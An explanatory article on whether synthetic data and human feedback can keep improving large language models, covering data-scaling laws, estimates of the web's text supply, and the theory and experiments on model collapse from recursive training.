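# Limits of Synthetic Data and Human Feedback in Improving Large Language Models

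## How language models learn from data, and why the supply became a question

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. For years that text came almost entirely from people, and the dependable way to get a better model was to train a bigger one on more of it. Developers now also train on text that models generate and on people's judgements of model answers. Researchers disagree about how far these newer sources can keep improving models, and much of the disagreement is about what a model can learn from each kind of data.

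### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

Language models process text as tokens, which are short strings, usually a word or a piece of one. Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer splits every document into a sequence of tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that a token in English is roughly 0.8 words, so a trillion tokens is about 800 billion words.

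At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The next-token loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is 0.69 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. Training averages this loss over many positions and gradually changes the parameters to reduce the average. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text. Some tokens are hard to predict. To put a high probability on the last line of a worked sum, for example, a model needs to have learned some arithmetic.

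Pretraining, the first and largest stage, consists almost entirely of next-token prediction on a huge corpus. Most of the data comes from the web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that many developers start from, holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). It excludes pages behind a login, which include much of social media. Developers then filter this data and add to it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens that includes web pages, mathematics, code, scientific papers and other long documents. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced, templated web pages to lower the risk of model collapse, the degradation that can occur when models train on earlier models' output.

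Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model answers and acts. Its data are demonstrations of good answers, preferences between answers, and rewards for successful attempts. In one small experiment, post-training taught models how to answer exam questions but gave them little of the knowledge needed to answer correctly. For *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the company Pleias and several universities pretrained two models of 600 million parameters on human documents, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. Neither model could give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question until it was post-trained on about 140,000 conversations and exam questions, which took 0.2% more compute. Even then, both models scored at chance on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

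The line between the stages has since blurred. Many developers now insert a "mid-training" stage, in which they train the model on billions of tokens of instructions, simulated code runs and records of software agents at work. But most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining, which is why people worry about the supply of text.

### What more data buys

Loss falls as data grows, and it falls in a regular way. For a model large enough that its size isn't the bottleneck, researchers fit the curve

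L(D) = E + B/D^β

Here L is the loss on text held back from training, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited data. It is above zero because human writing is not fully predictable: many different words could reasonably follow "she opened the", and no amount of training changes that. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, accordingly read the floor as the entropy of the text itself. B/D^β is the reducible loss, the part that more data can remove. B sets how large that part is, and the exponent β sets how quickly it shrinks. (The full law has one more term, A/N^α, for the loss that comes from having only N parameters.)

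If β is 0.3, doubling the data cuts the reducible loss by about 19%, because 2^−0.3 is about 0.81. Halving the reducible loss takes about ten times as much data (2^(1/0.3)), and cutting it to a quarter takes about a hundred times as much. Kim and colleagues fitted lower exponents, 0.23 to 0.24, in small runs that began at 200 million tokens. With those exponents, doubling the data cuts the reducible loss by only about 15%, and halving it takes 18 to 20 times as much data.

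So a developer who relies on data alone has to keep multiplying the supply, because adding a fixed amount each year soon makes very little difference. This conclusion is tentative because the law is only a curve fitted to observed results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats it as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one regime to another.

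The classical law also assumes that the model sees each token only once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that researchers calibrated it when text was cheap and they didn't have to choose between buying new data and repeating the old. Repetition helps for a while. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that it can make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. But Kim and colleagues found that a model of 300 million parameters eventually got worse when they kept repeating the same 200 million tokens, because it began to memorise them. They got much better results by averaging over several models and using up to 30 times the usual regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters small. They estimate that the standard recipe would need about five times as much data to match their best one. This gain is large but fixed in size, and more data would still be better.

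*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the formula to cover such derived tokens. It replaces D with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of tokens made by repeating, paraphrasing or generating from the original text. The coefficient η, between 0 and 1, is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one. Much of the disagreement over synthetic text is about how large η is, at least for those who accept loss as the measure.

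### How much human text there is

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, did the most to draw public attention to the supply of training data. In 2022 its researchers forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026. In 2024 they changed the forecast to a later date, partly because developers had learned to get more from the data they already had, PBS reported in *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*.

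The 2024 version begins with raw counts. Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the average amount of plain text per page. They estimated the rest of the web from the number of internet users and how much each one writes.

| Stock of text | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
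| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Much web text is poor training material. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. They then scaled this amount up by a factor of up to five, because models can benefit from repeated passes over the same text. This gave an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

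The largest datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens at the time and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, while the indexed web grew by somewhere between 0% and 10% a year. Projected demand for text reached the available supply between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. "Running out" here means that a single training run would use about as much text as the whole effective stock. Later runs could use the same text again, but developers could no longer train on several times more.

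The forecast period has only just begun, and the largest datasets of known size are smaller than the forecast implied. At growth of 2.4-fold a year, the largest would have reached 58 to 86 trillion tokens in 2026. DeepSeek trained the larger of its V4 models on 33 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion and has published no total for the newer Qwen3.8, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026). Each of these datasets is roughly a ninth to an eighth of the effective stock. Several leading developers do not publish their figures, so the true maximum may be higher.

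Part of the shortfall has little to do with text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Overall compute has still grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which puts the largest known training run, Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 operations. Villalobos and colleagues had expected the stock of text to be fully in use at about 5×10^28, a hundred times more. At fivefold growth a year, compute would reach that level in a little under three years. If developers put that compute into pretraining, full use of the stock near the end of the decade still looks reasonable. *Practical Scaling Laws* already describes the largest pretraining runs as starting to "revisit tokens as scraped text runs out".

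Increasing the training data ninefold, from 33 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, would cut the reducible loss by just under half at β = 0.3. So the public web has, very roughly, enough text for one more halving. The next would need some three quadrillion tokens, which is the estimate for the whole web, private messages included. Villalobos and colleagues thought that training on text from closed platforms and messaging apps would delay the bottleneck by only a year and a half and would gravely violate users' privacy. They also estimated that paying ten million people to type all day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

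### The substitutes, and the dispute over them

Three other sources of training signal come up again and again.

Synthetic data is training text, or another training signal, that comes from a model or an automated pipeline rather than directly from a human writer. A developer might have a model rewrite web pages as textbook exercises. Models can produce plenty of it. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, and a year of output at that rate would come close to the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl.

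A preference comparison records which of two model answers a judge prefers. The judge is usually a person, since choosing the better answer takes less work than writing one. Developers fit a reward model to many of these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

A verifier is a procedure outside the model that checks an output, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a comparison with a known answer. With a verifier, a model can train on its own attempts, because the check separates good attempts from bad ones. AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, trained only on synthetic data of this sort.

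The pessimistic position is that human data is running out and that nothing can take its place. The best-known statement of the first claim came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He argued that compute keeps growing while there is only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel. He then named agents and synthetic data as what comes next, so the talk is poor evidence for the second claim, though people often cite it for both.

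The most prominent evidence for that half comes from a different source, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Gal and colleagues, 2024), which found that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects, in which the rarer parts of the original distribution disappear. This finding applies to indiscriminate training, which few developers would do on purpose.

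David Silver, a key developer of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, are on the other side. Their 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, nevertheless accepts much of Sutskever's diagnosis. In mathematics, coding and science, they wrote, what models can extract from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). They propose that agents act in the world and learn from what happens. The data would then improve as the agent does, whereas they expect that "any static procedure for synthetically generating data will quickly become outstripped" (quoted in Biagio Antonelli's notes on the essay).

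Optimists disagree about that last line. Sutton has since taken a stronger position. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake". But Villalobos and colleagues count it among the most promising ways around the bottleneck. They thought developers would likely get past the limit, though they were unsure whether success in areas where answers are easy to check, like mathematics and programming, would carry over to ordinary language. So someone can believe that progress will continue without human text and still think that most generated text is worthless. The underlying question is whether a given source adds anything the model did not already have.

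### Three meanings of progress

There are at least three kinds of progress, but people on all sides tend to speak of them as one thing and often use evidence for one kind as evidence for another.

The scaling law describes a model's loss on human text. Loss is a precise measure, and models with lower loss usually do better on more practical measures too. For example, the best combination of models that Kim and colleagues built for low loss also beat their best ordinary model by 9% on average across three standard benchmarks.

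Models can also score higher on known tasks when their losses offer no clear comparison. Alongside their two models trained on human documents, the Pleias researchers trained a third of the same size and design on synthetic text generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. It beat the other two by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tasks and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. Training loss could not have settled the comparison, because each model's loss is measured on its own corpus, and a model that trains on the same Wikipedia text 17 times will reach a low loss on it. How well synthetic text works in this case also depends heavily on the test, since the synthetic-data model did markedly worse than a comparable open model on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

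Other abilities appeared in no earlier model and no training text. These are the abilities Silver and Sutton hope for when they write of new theorems and scientific breakthroughs. Benchmark scores are weak evidence of them, since a small model can raise its score by copying a larger one. The clearest evidence is a result that was new to everyone, such as a proof of an open problem. For other results, someone has to search the training text to show that the ability wasn't already there, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) counts only a few projects that release their training data in full.

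## Model collapse: what happens when models train only on earlier models' output

The simplest way to test whether model output adds anything is to train models only on it. Researchers who do this over several generations of models find that the later ones get worse. They call this model collapse, though papers differ on what has to get worse, and by how much, for it to count.

The usual procedure is the replace loop:

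1. Fit a model to a dataset. In the first round the data come from people.
2. Generate a new dataset from the model, usually of the same size.
3. Discard the old dataset.
4. Fit a new model to the generated data and go back to step 2.

After the first round of the replace loop, human text influences later models only through what the first model learned from it. If that model got something wrong, later models can't correct it, because the data that would show the mistake are gone. The replace loop is useful because it isolates the effect of model output and shows the worst case of what could happen by accident if model-written pages came to dominate the web that developers scrape. In a milder variant, the accumulate loop, researchers keep the old data and add to it.

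### Three kinds of error

Shumailov, Gal and colleagues trace the damage to three kinds of error, which compound from one generation to the next.

The main error comes from finite samples. A dataset of any fixed size leaves out some things by chance, mostly rare ones, so the next model cannot learn them. This error would disappear if the samples were infinitely large.

A limited model class causes another kind of error. If the data form two separate humps and the model can only represent one, the fit will be wrong no matter how much data there is. On its own, this error doesn't grow after the first generation, because the second model can represent whatever the first one produced.

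The last comes from imperfect training. The learning procedure and the choice of what to optimise both have biases that would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

A more flexible model may fit the true distribution more closely, but it may also fit random quirks in its training sample and pass them on to later models, so added flexibility is not always safer.

Shumailov and colleagues also divide collapse into two phases. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with far less variety. Early collapse is easy to miss because it hardly changes scores on tests made up mostly of common cases.

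### How a rare phrase disappears

Finite sampling is the one error that can be worked out exactly with simple mathematics. Suppose that a phrase has frequency p in a model's output and that the next dataset consists of n independent draws. Each draw misses the phrase with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If p is 1 in 100,000 and n is 100,000, the phrase should turn up once on average. But about 37% of the time it does not turn up at all. A model that learns by counting will then give it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. (A neural network never assigns exactly zero, so in practice the loss is less final. Still, the network has lost its evidence of how common the phrase was.)

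A phrase that survives one generation can still disappear in a later one. It may have appeared once or three times, and the next generation samples from that new frequency. Its count therefore drifts up and down until it reaches zero, where it stays.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long this takes. If a word occurs λ times in the original data, the chance that it is still present after k generations is about 1 − exp(−λg_k), where g_1 = 1 and each further value follows from the one before by g_(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g_k). The formula gives these odds of survival:

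| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

A word therefore lasts for a number of generations roughly proportional to its original count. Suresh and colleagues conclude, fairly reassuringly, that common words and phrases would take a very long time to disappear. Their bounds also held well when they tested them on simple word-sequence models of Wikipedia text, generating a million tokens per generation. The top row of the table is less reassuring, though, because much of what people know appears in writing only a handful of times.

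The phrase's average frequency over many runs of the loop never changes, because the runs in which it vanishes are balanced by runs in which it came up two or three times. If the loop goes on long enough, a single phrase takes over the whole dataset, and the chance that any given phrase does so equals its original frequency. So the phrase in the example dies out in 99,999 runs out of 100,000 and fills every line in the remaining one. Its average frequency is still 1 in 100,000, even though no single run ends near that frequency.

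### How a distribution narrows

The same thing happens to a quantity that varies continuously. Suppose we draw n = 100 values from a one-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². We compute the mean and variance of these values and use them to define the next Gaussian, then draw 100 values from that one, and so on.

At each step the new variance is the old one multiplied by a random factor:

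σ²_(t+1) = σ²_t × χ²_(n−1) / (n−1)

Here χ²_(n−1) is the sum of n − 1 squared draws from a standard bell curve. Its average is n − 1, so the factor averages 1. Averaged over many runs, the variance therefore stays at σ² in every generation.

Yet almost every run collapses, because a run multiplies its factors together. Suppose for simplicity that each factor is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chances. The average factor is 1, but one step down and one step up leave 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the starting value. A typical run has about as many steps up as down, so it shrinks, while a few runs with many more steps up grow enormously and keep the average across runs from falling.

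To get the typical rate, take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The average logarithm of the real factor is slightly negative, about −1/(n−1), so after t generations the typical variance is about

σ² × exp(−t/(n−1))

With n = 100, the typical variance after 100 generations is 0.36 of the original. Runs vary widely at this point, and about a quarter of them have more variance than they began with. After 1,000 generations, the typical variance is 0.00004 of the original, and only about one run in eighty has more variance than it began with.

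The mean also drifts. Each refit moves it by a random amount whose variance is the current variance divided by n. Since the current variance is σ² on average, the expected squared distance from the original mean grows by σ²/n per generation, reaching tσ²/n after t generations. For n = 100, the root-mean-square drift is one original standard deviation at generation 100. In almost any single run, the drift eventually stops because the steps shrink along with the variance, leaving a narrow distribution that is usually centered away from the original mean.

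Shumailov and colleagues proved that, for Gaussians in any number of dimensions, the variance goes to zero over successive generations with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Suresh and colleagues bounded how slow the collapse can be. The probability that the standard deviation still exceeds ε after k generations is at most (σ_0/ε) × exp(−k/(4n−1)), where σ_0 is the initial standard deviation. The typical run collapses faster than this bound guarantees.

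All of these rates depend on n. With a million samples per generation instead of 100, a hundred generations would reduce the typical variance by about 0.01%. Finite sampling can still remove rare items from a dataset that large, but it can't quickly narrow the distribution as a whole. When a language model degrades within five or ten generations, the other two errors or the way the researchers generated the text must also be contributing.

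### The experiment in *Nature*

For their main language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125M, Meta's 125-million-parameter model. They started each generation from an already pretrained model and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it a little further on a small dataset. The original dataset was wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut it into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the model each block as a prompt, and had it write the next 64 tokens. These continuations made up the next generation's dataset, which was as large as the original. They ran this loop for nine generations and repeated it five times with different random seeds.

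They measured the result in perplexity, which is e raised to the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125M scored 115 on held-out Wikipedia text before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles.

When no original data was kept, perplexity in the later generations rose by 20 to 28 points, from 34 to between 54 and 62. Measured in loss, that increase erased between two fifths and a half of the improvement from fine-tuning on real text. This is serious damage for a few rounds of training, but the models still predicted Wikipedia much better than the untuned model did, so "collapse" is a strong word for these results.

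In a second condition, they mixed a random 10% of the original data back in at every generation, and performance fell only slightly. These models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, which may explain some of the difference in performance between the two conditions, but the difference is large enough that the original data probably accounts for most of it.

Later generations produced more sequences to which the first model would have assigned high probability, as one would expect if the tails were disappearing. They also produced more sequences that the first model would hardly ever have generated, which are accumulated mistakes. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued it with a muddled but relevant paragraph on Perpendicular Revival architecture. The fifth generation continued it with a list of languages, and the ninth with a list of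 jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Repetition like this is common in small models, so Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising it. The models then performed worse, with perplexity doubling compared with the original, apparently because they avoided repeats by choosing poorer continuations, which later models then learned from.

The experiment differs from the mathematical analysis in two ways that affect how much can be concluded from it. Every prompt came from a real article, so the models received some human text in each generation, which probably slowed the damage. The decoding method probably sped it up. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and discards the rest, so unusual wordings rarely appear in the output even when the model has learned them well. The experiment therefore removes the tails of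 the distribution by design as well as by accident. The researchers thought it would be easy to show the same effect in larger models trained from scratch, but chose not to, citing the carbon emissions.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained image models from scratch at each generation. In one loop they trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces, and in another they trained a diffusion model on handwritten digits. When they sampled without bias, the quality and diversity of the images fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces grew stronger at every generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth.

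Biasing the sampling towards typical images, as practitioners often do because the results look better, maintained or even improved quality but made diversity fall faster. A model trained on digits kept producing perfectly readable ones, but gradually came to draw only one version of each. A developer looking at individual outputs would see nothing wrong, which is one reason to distrust sample quality as a test for collapse. Text generation has the same kind of setting, and developers commonly use it to favour typical outputs too.

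### What a missing tail does to the scaling law

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Tale of Tails* that losing rare cases undermines the main reason for collecting more data, because most of the gain from a larger dataset comes from the rare cases in it.

Their simplest model treats knowledge as a list of separate items, ranked by how often they occur. The item at rank i occurs with probability proportional to i^(−a), where a is greater than 1. Word frequencies follow a curve of roughly this shape. The learner does nothing but memorise: it answers correctly about any item that it has seen and wrongly about any that it hasn't. After T examples its error is proportional to

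T^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/a

This has the same form as the reducible loss in the scaling law for language models, with c in place of β. If a is 3/2, c is 1/3, close to the exponents that people measure in practice. The learner picks up the common items almost at once, and after that it improves only by seeing rarer and rarer ones.

Now suppose that the examples come from a model that never produces anything beyond rank k. Up to constant factors, the error on real data becomes

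T^(−c) + k^(−(a−1))

The second term is the total frequency of the missing items, which does not depend on T. With a = 3/2 and a cut at rank 1,000, the missing items make up about 2.4% of real cases, and the learner will get those wrong however many examples it trains on. The curve follows the ordinary scaling law at first, when synthetic examples help almost as much as real ones. It flattens at around k^a examples, about 30,000 here, after which more synthetic examples do not help.

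Common sampling settings can cause the cut. Top-p sampling excludes all but the most probable tokens, and a low temperature shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely. But a cut appears even without these settings, because a generator's T_0 training examples include items only down to about rank T_0^(1/a). Substituting this rank for k turns the second term into T_0^(−c), the generator's own error. In this mathematical model, then, training a student on more of the generator's text can reduce the student's error to the generator's level but no further.

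Dohmatob and colleagues derive an error of T^(−c) + nT_0^(−c) after n generations, so the extra error grows in proportion to n. Growth may be slower where sampling is the only source of loss, because under Suresh and colleagues' formula, an item that has lasted ten generations has usually become common enough to last several more.

The argument is based on a learner that cannot generalise. A real language model can often handle a case it has never seen by working it out from cases it has, and a missing tail does less harm in such cases. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on trained networks. One was a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When it was trained on random pairs of integers with their correct divisors, it learned new divisors in bursts as the data grew. It stopped improving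 earlier when trained on another model's output, and never learned some of the divisors that model had learned.

The other test used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and about 2.2 million passages of Wikipedia text. The model received the first 96 tokens of each passage and wrote the last 32, with top-p and temperature both set to a mild 0.9. Successive generations trained only on those endings. The first generation's text was still useful, though less so than the original, and the second generation's was markedly worse. The curves flattened more than the theory had predicted.

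Under the same theory, if even a small fixed share of the examples is real, the error eventually starts to fall again after the plateau, though this may take a very large dataset. In the Llama experiment, mixing in 2% of the original text made the damage much smaller.

### Loops run in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments measure effects that users would notice, rather than perplexity. Code is a good subject because tests can show whether a program works. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code models on their own programs for five rounds. In each round, the current model wrote solutions for a fixed pool of prompts, and 5,000 of those solutions became the training data for the next round. The table shows the results when the training data was not filtered. It gives the share of problems that each model solved on a single attempt in HumanEval+ and MBPP+,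 two standard sets of short programming problems.

| Model | Parameters | HumanEval+, before and after | MBPP+, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 1.1 billion | 17.1% → 7.3% | 29.4% → 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.5 billion | 37.2% → 4.3% | 58.2% → 8.2% |
| StarCoder2 | 3 billion | 27.4% → 10.4% | 49.2% → 17.2% |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 28.7% → 13.4% | 38.8% → 21.4% |

Every model lost at least 44% of its score on both tests. Qwen2.5-Coder started with the highest scores but ended near the bottom, so a strong start did not prevent the decline. The largest model declined least, which may be a sign that size helps, but the four models differ in much more than size. Song and colleagues also ran loops with automatic filters on the code, and the models in those loops still ended below their starting scores.

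To study social bias, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then completed biographies from their first 30 tokens, trained on the results, and repeated this five times. Their score for the gap between how well the model recognised a profession for men and for women rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The model came to favour women more strongly for nurses and men more strongly for professors, exaggerating associations that were already present. Its accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 42.1% to 32.1%.

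Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual warning signs appear. The first round supports this, since the gap had already reached 15.8 while the exam score had barely moved. They also point out that perplexity kept improving, from 16.1 to 10.6, but they measured it on each round's own training data. The improvement therefore shows that the model's text was becoming easier to predict, which is a symptom of collapse. The bias also did not keep growing in every version. When they prompted the model with three example biographies instead of an opening, the gap rose to 18.8 by the second round and then fell back to 13.5, by which time the exam score was at the level of guessing.

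In the loops just described, each round continued training the previous round's model. When Proskurina and colleagues instead started every round from the same earlier model and passed on only the text, the exam score fell by 3 points instead of 10, to 39.1%. Most of the decline in general knowledge therefore seems to come from repeatedly retraining one small model on a narrow set of biographies. The gender gap still rose to 17.9, so the synthetic text itself seems to carry the bias.

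The evidence on factual accuracy is thinner. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on its own continuations of Wikipedia passages and tested it on five school and general-knowledge subjects. When half the data was synthetic, the model's answers stayed fluent and well formed but were increasingly wrong. With only synthetic data, the model passed through that stage quickly, and by the eighth generation one sample mostly repeated the phrase "of the neighboring kingdoms". The pattern is plausible, but the study covers one small model and 100 questions per subject, and its description of the method is inconsistent about which share of the data was real.

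Some of the speed of collapse in these experiments may come from how software handles random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random draws. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, ran loops on eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and traced the fastest loss of variety to the seed. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, texts generated in a batch with one shared seed get identical draws at each position. The draws then favour the same token at, say, the fifth position of thousands of unrelated texts. The next model learns to favour that token, and reusing the seed favours it again.

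Liu and Han measured the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique in the output of the 1.6-billion-parameter version of StableLM-2. When all texts shared one seed that was reused every generation, the fraction fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. It ended at 0.95 when they changed the shared seed between generations, and stayed above 0.99 when each text had its own seed. They also found signs of seed reuse in the published data of a peer-reviewed collapse study that used a 27-billion-parameter model. This objection does not apply to the result in *Nature*, because beam search involves no random draws.

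Even with the seeds fixed, five of the eight models drifted slowly, much as the theory of accumulating sampling error would suggest. The other three became incoherent within three generations. Their variety scores stayed high because nonsense rarely repeats itself, so relying on a single measure can leave collapse undetected.

All the models in these loops are small. The largest have 7 billion parameters and the one in *Nature* had 125 million, whereas DeepSeek-V3, an open model released at the end of 2024, has 671 billion. The biographies came to about 2 million tokens, while the largest known pretraining sets have more than 30 trillion. Larger samples slow the loss of everything but the rarest items, and a larger model can represent the data more faithfully, so collapse at full scale could well take more generations. But a larger model can also reproduce its predecessor's errors more faithfully,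 and Proskurina and colleagues caution that frontier models may behave differently. The number of generations before a small model collapses is therefore a poor guide to the number for a large one.

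## Whether collapse still happens when human text stays in the mix

Human-written text remains available after each new model is trained, so the replace loop doesn't reflect what developers do very well. Researchers have therefore also studied loops that keep the human text. Some report that collapse no longer happens, while others have proved that 1% synthetic data in a training set can be enough to cause it. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because they define "collapse" differently.

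### Eight definitions

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, which fall into three rough groups:

| What gets worse | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Average error on real data | It rises at all; it rises catastrophically; it grows without limit over the generations |
| Shape of the distribution | Variety shrinks towards zero; distinct clusters vanish or blur together; rare cases disappear; models produce things that real data never contain |
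| Value of more data | The scaling law changes |

Because researchers define collapse differently, they can read the same result in opposite ways. Alemohammad and colleagues ran one loop in which they kept their real photographs of faces and added generated faces in every round. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because they counted any rise in error. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) concluded from the same curve that the loop had avoided collapse, which they define as error that grows without limit.

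The meaning of "collapse" can also shift within a single paper. Shumailov and colleagues define it as the loss of rare cases, followed by a blurring of the whole distribution. They also prove that a chain of fitted Gaussians moves ever further from the original on average, but the growing distance comes from the wandering mean. The shrinking variance, which removes the tails, adds only a limited amount. Schaeffer and colleagues think a casual reader would easily miss this.

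To judge which kinds of collapse are likely, they list five conditions they think describe how leading developers pretrain. Compute grows, datasets grow, and data quality improves. Synthetic text is added to human text instead of replacing it, and the human share of the total falls, though perhaps not to zero. Giving more weight to studies that fit these conditions better, they conclude that average error on real data will neither jump catastrophically nor grow without limit. But they expect models to lose some rare cases and some whole clusters of data, cannot tell how many or how fast, and warn that the harm often falls on particular subgroups of people. They also think the scaling law may change.

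Schaeffer and his co-author Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the two main studies in which keeping the old data prevented collapse, so I would not treat their verdict as neutral.

Both studies also measure average error. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew, nobody had worked out how keeping the old data affects the tails of the distribution.

Their argument from timescales has the same gap. In a simple loop that learns by counting, the number of generations until one item takes over everything grows with the dataset. They calculate that with a quadrillion tokens, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But the rarest phrases start to vanish in the first round, however large the dataset is.

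### The accumulate loop

In the accumulate loop, researchers keep the original data and add each new batch of synthetic data to it. If each batch is as large as the original, the model at generation n trains on n batches, only one of which is real, so the real share is 10% at generation 10 and 1% at generation 100. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider this pessimistic because no new human data is added and nobody filters the synthetic data.

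They worked out the effect exactly for linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number y from d input values. The true rule is linear, and each observed y includes random noise with variance σ². The first model fits T real examples. It then labels the same inputs itself, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those labels. If each generation trains only on the newest labels, the expected error of generation n is

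σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

If it trains on all the labels so far, the expected error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the batch that arrives in round i makes up only 1/i of the data. Its noise therefore moves the fit by only 1/i as much as it would alone, and squaring this gives 1/i².

A bigger dataset is not enough by itself. Suppose that the researchers discard the old data but generate a fresh synthetic dataset that is as large as the accumulated one would have been. The sum then becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but has no limit. Relative to the first model, the errors are:

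| Generation | Replace | Replace, with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Under accumulation, even the thousandth model's error is only 64% larger than the first's, so error does not grow out of control. The hundredth model has trained on a hundred times as much data as the first, but the 99 synthetic batches, though they did little damage, gave it no new information. If those batches had been real data, its error would have been roughly a hundredth of the first model's.

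Experiments with language models are consistent with this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories, to train models of 9 to 125 million parameters, starting from scratch in every round. When new synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, loss on held-out stories rose in every configuration, and by the eighth round the largest model was producing words like "possibilitant". When the synthetic stories were added to the original stories instead, loss stayed level or fell. Models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the size of the training set does not by itself explain the difference.

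TinyStories is an odd stand-in for human text, though, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it. Its stories are also at a kindergarten reading level, so they probably contain few rare cases for a model to lose.

The same researchers' image experiment suggests that a model can lose less common features even when its average error rises slowly. They trained image generators called variational autoencoders on 200,000 photographs of faces. With accumulation, the error still rose from round to round, but much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details like glasses and accessories, even though every real photograph was still in the training set.

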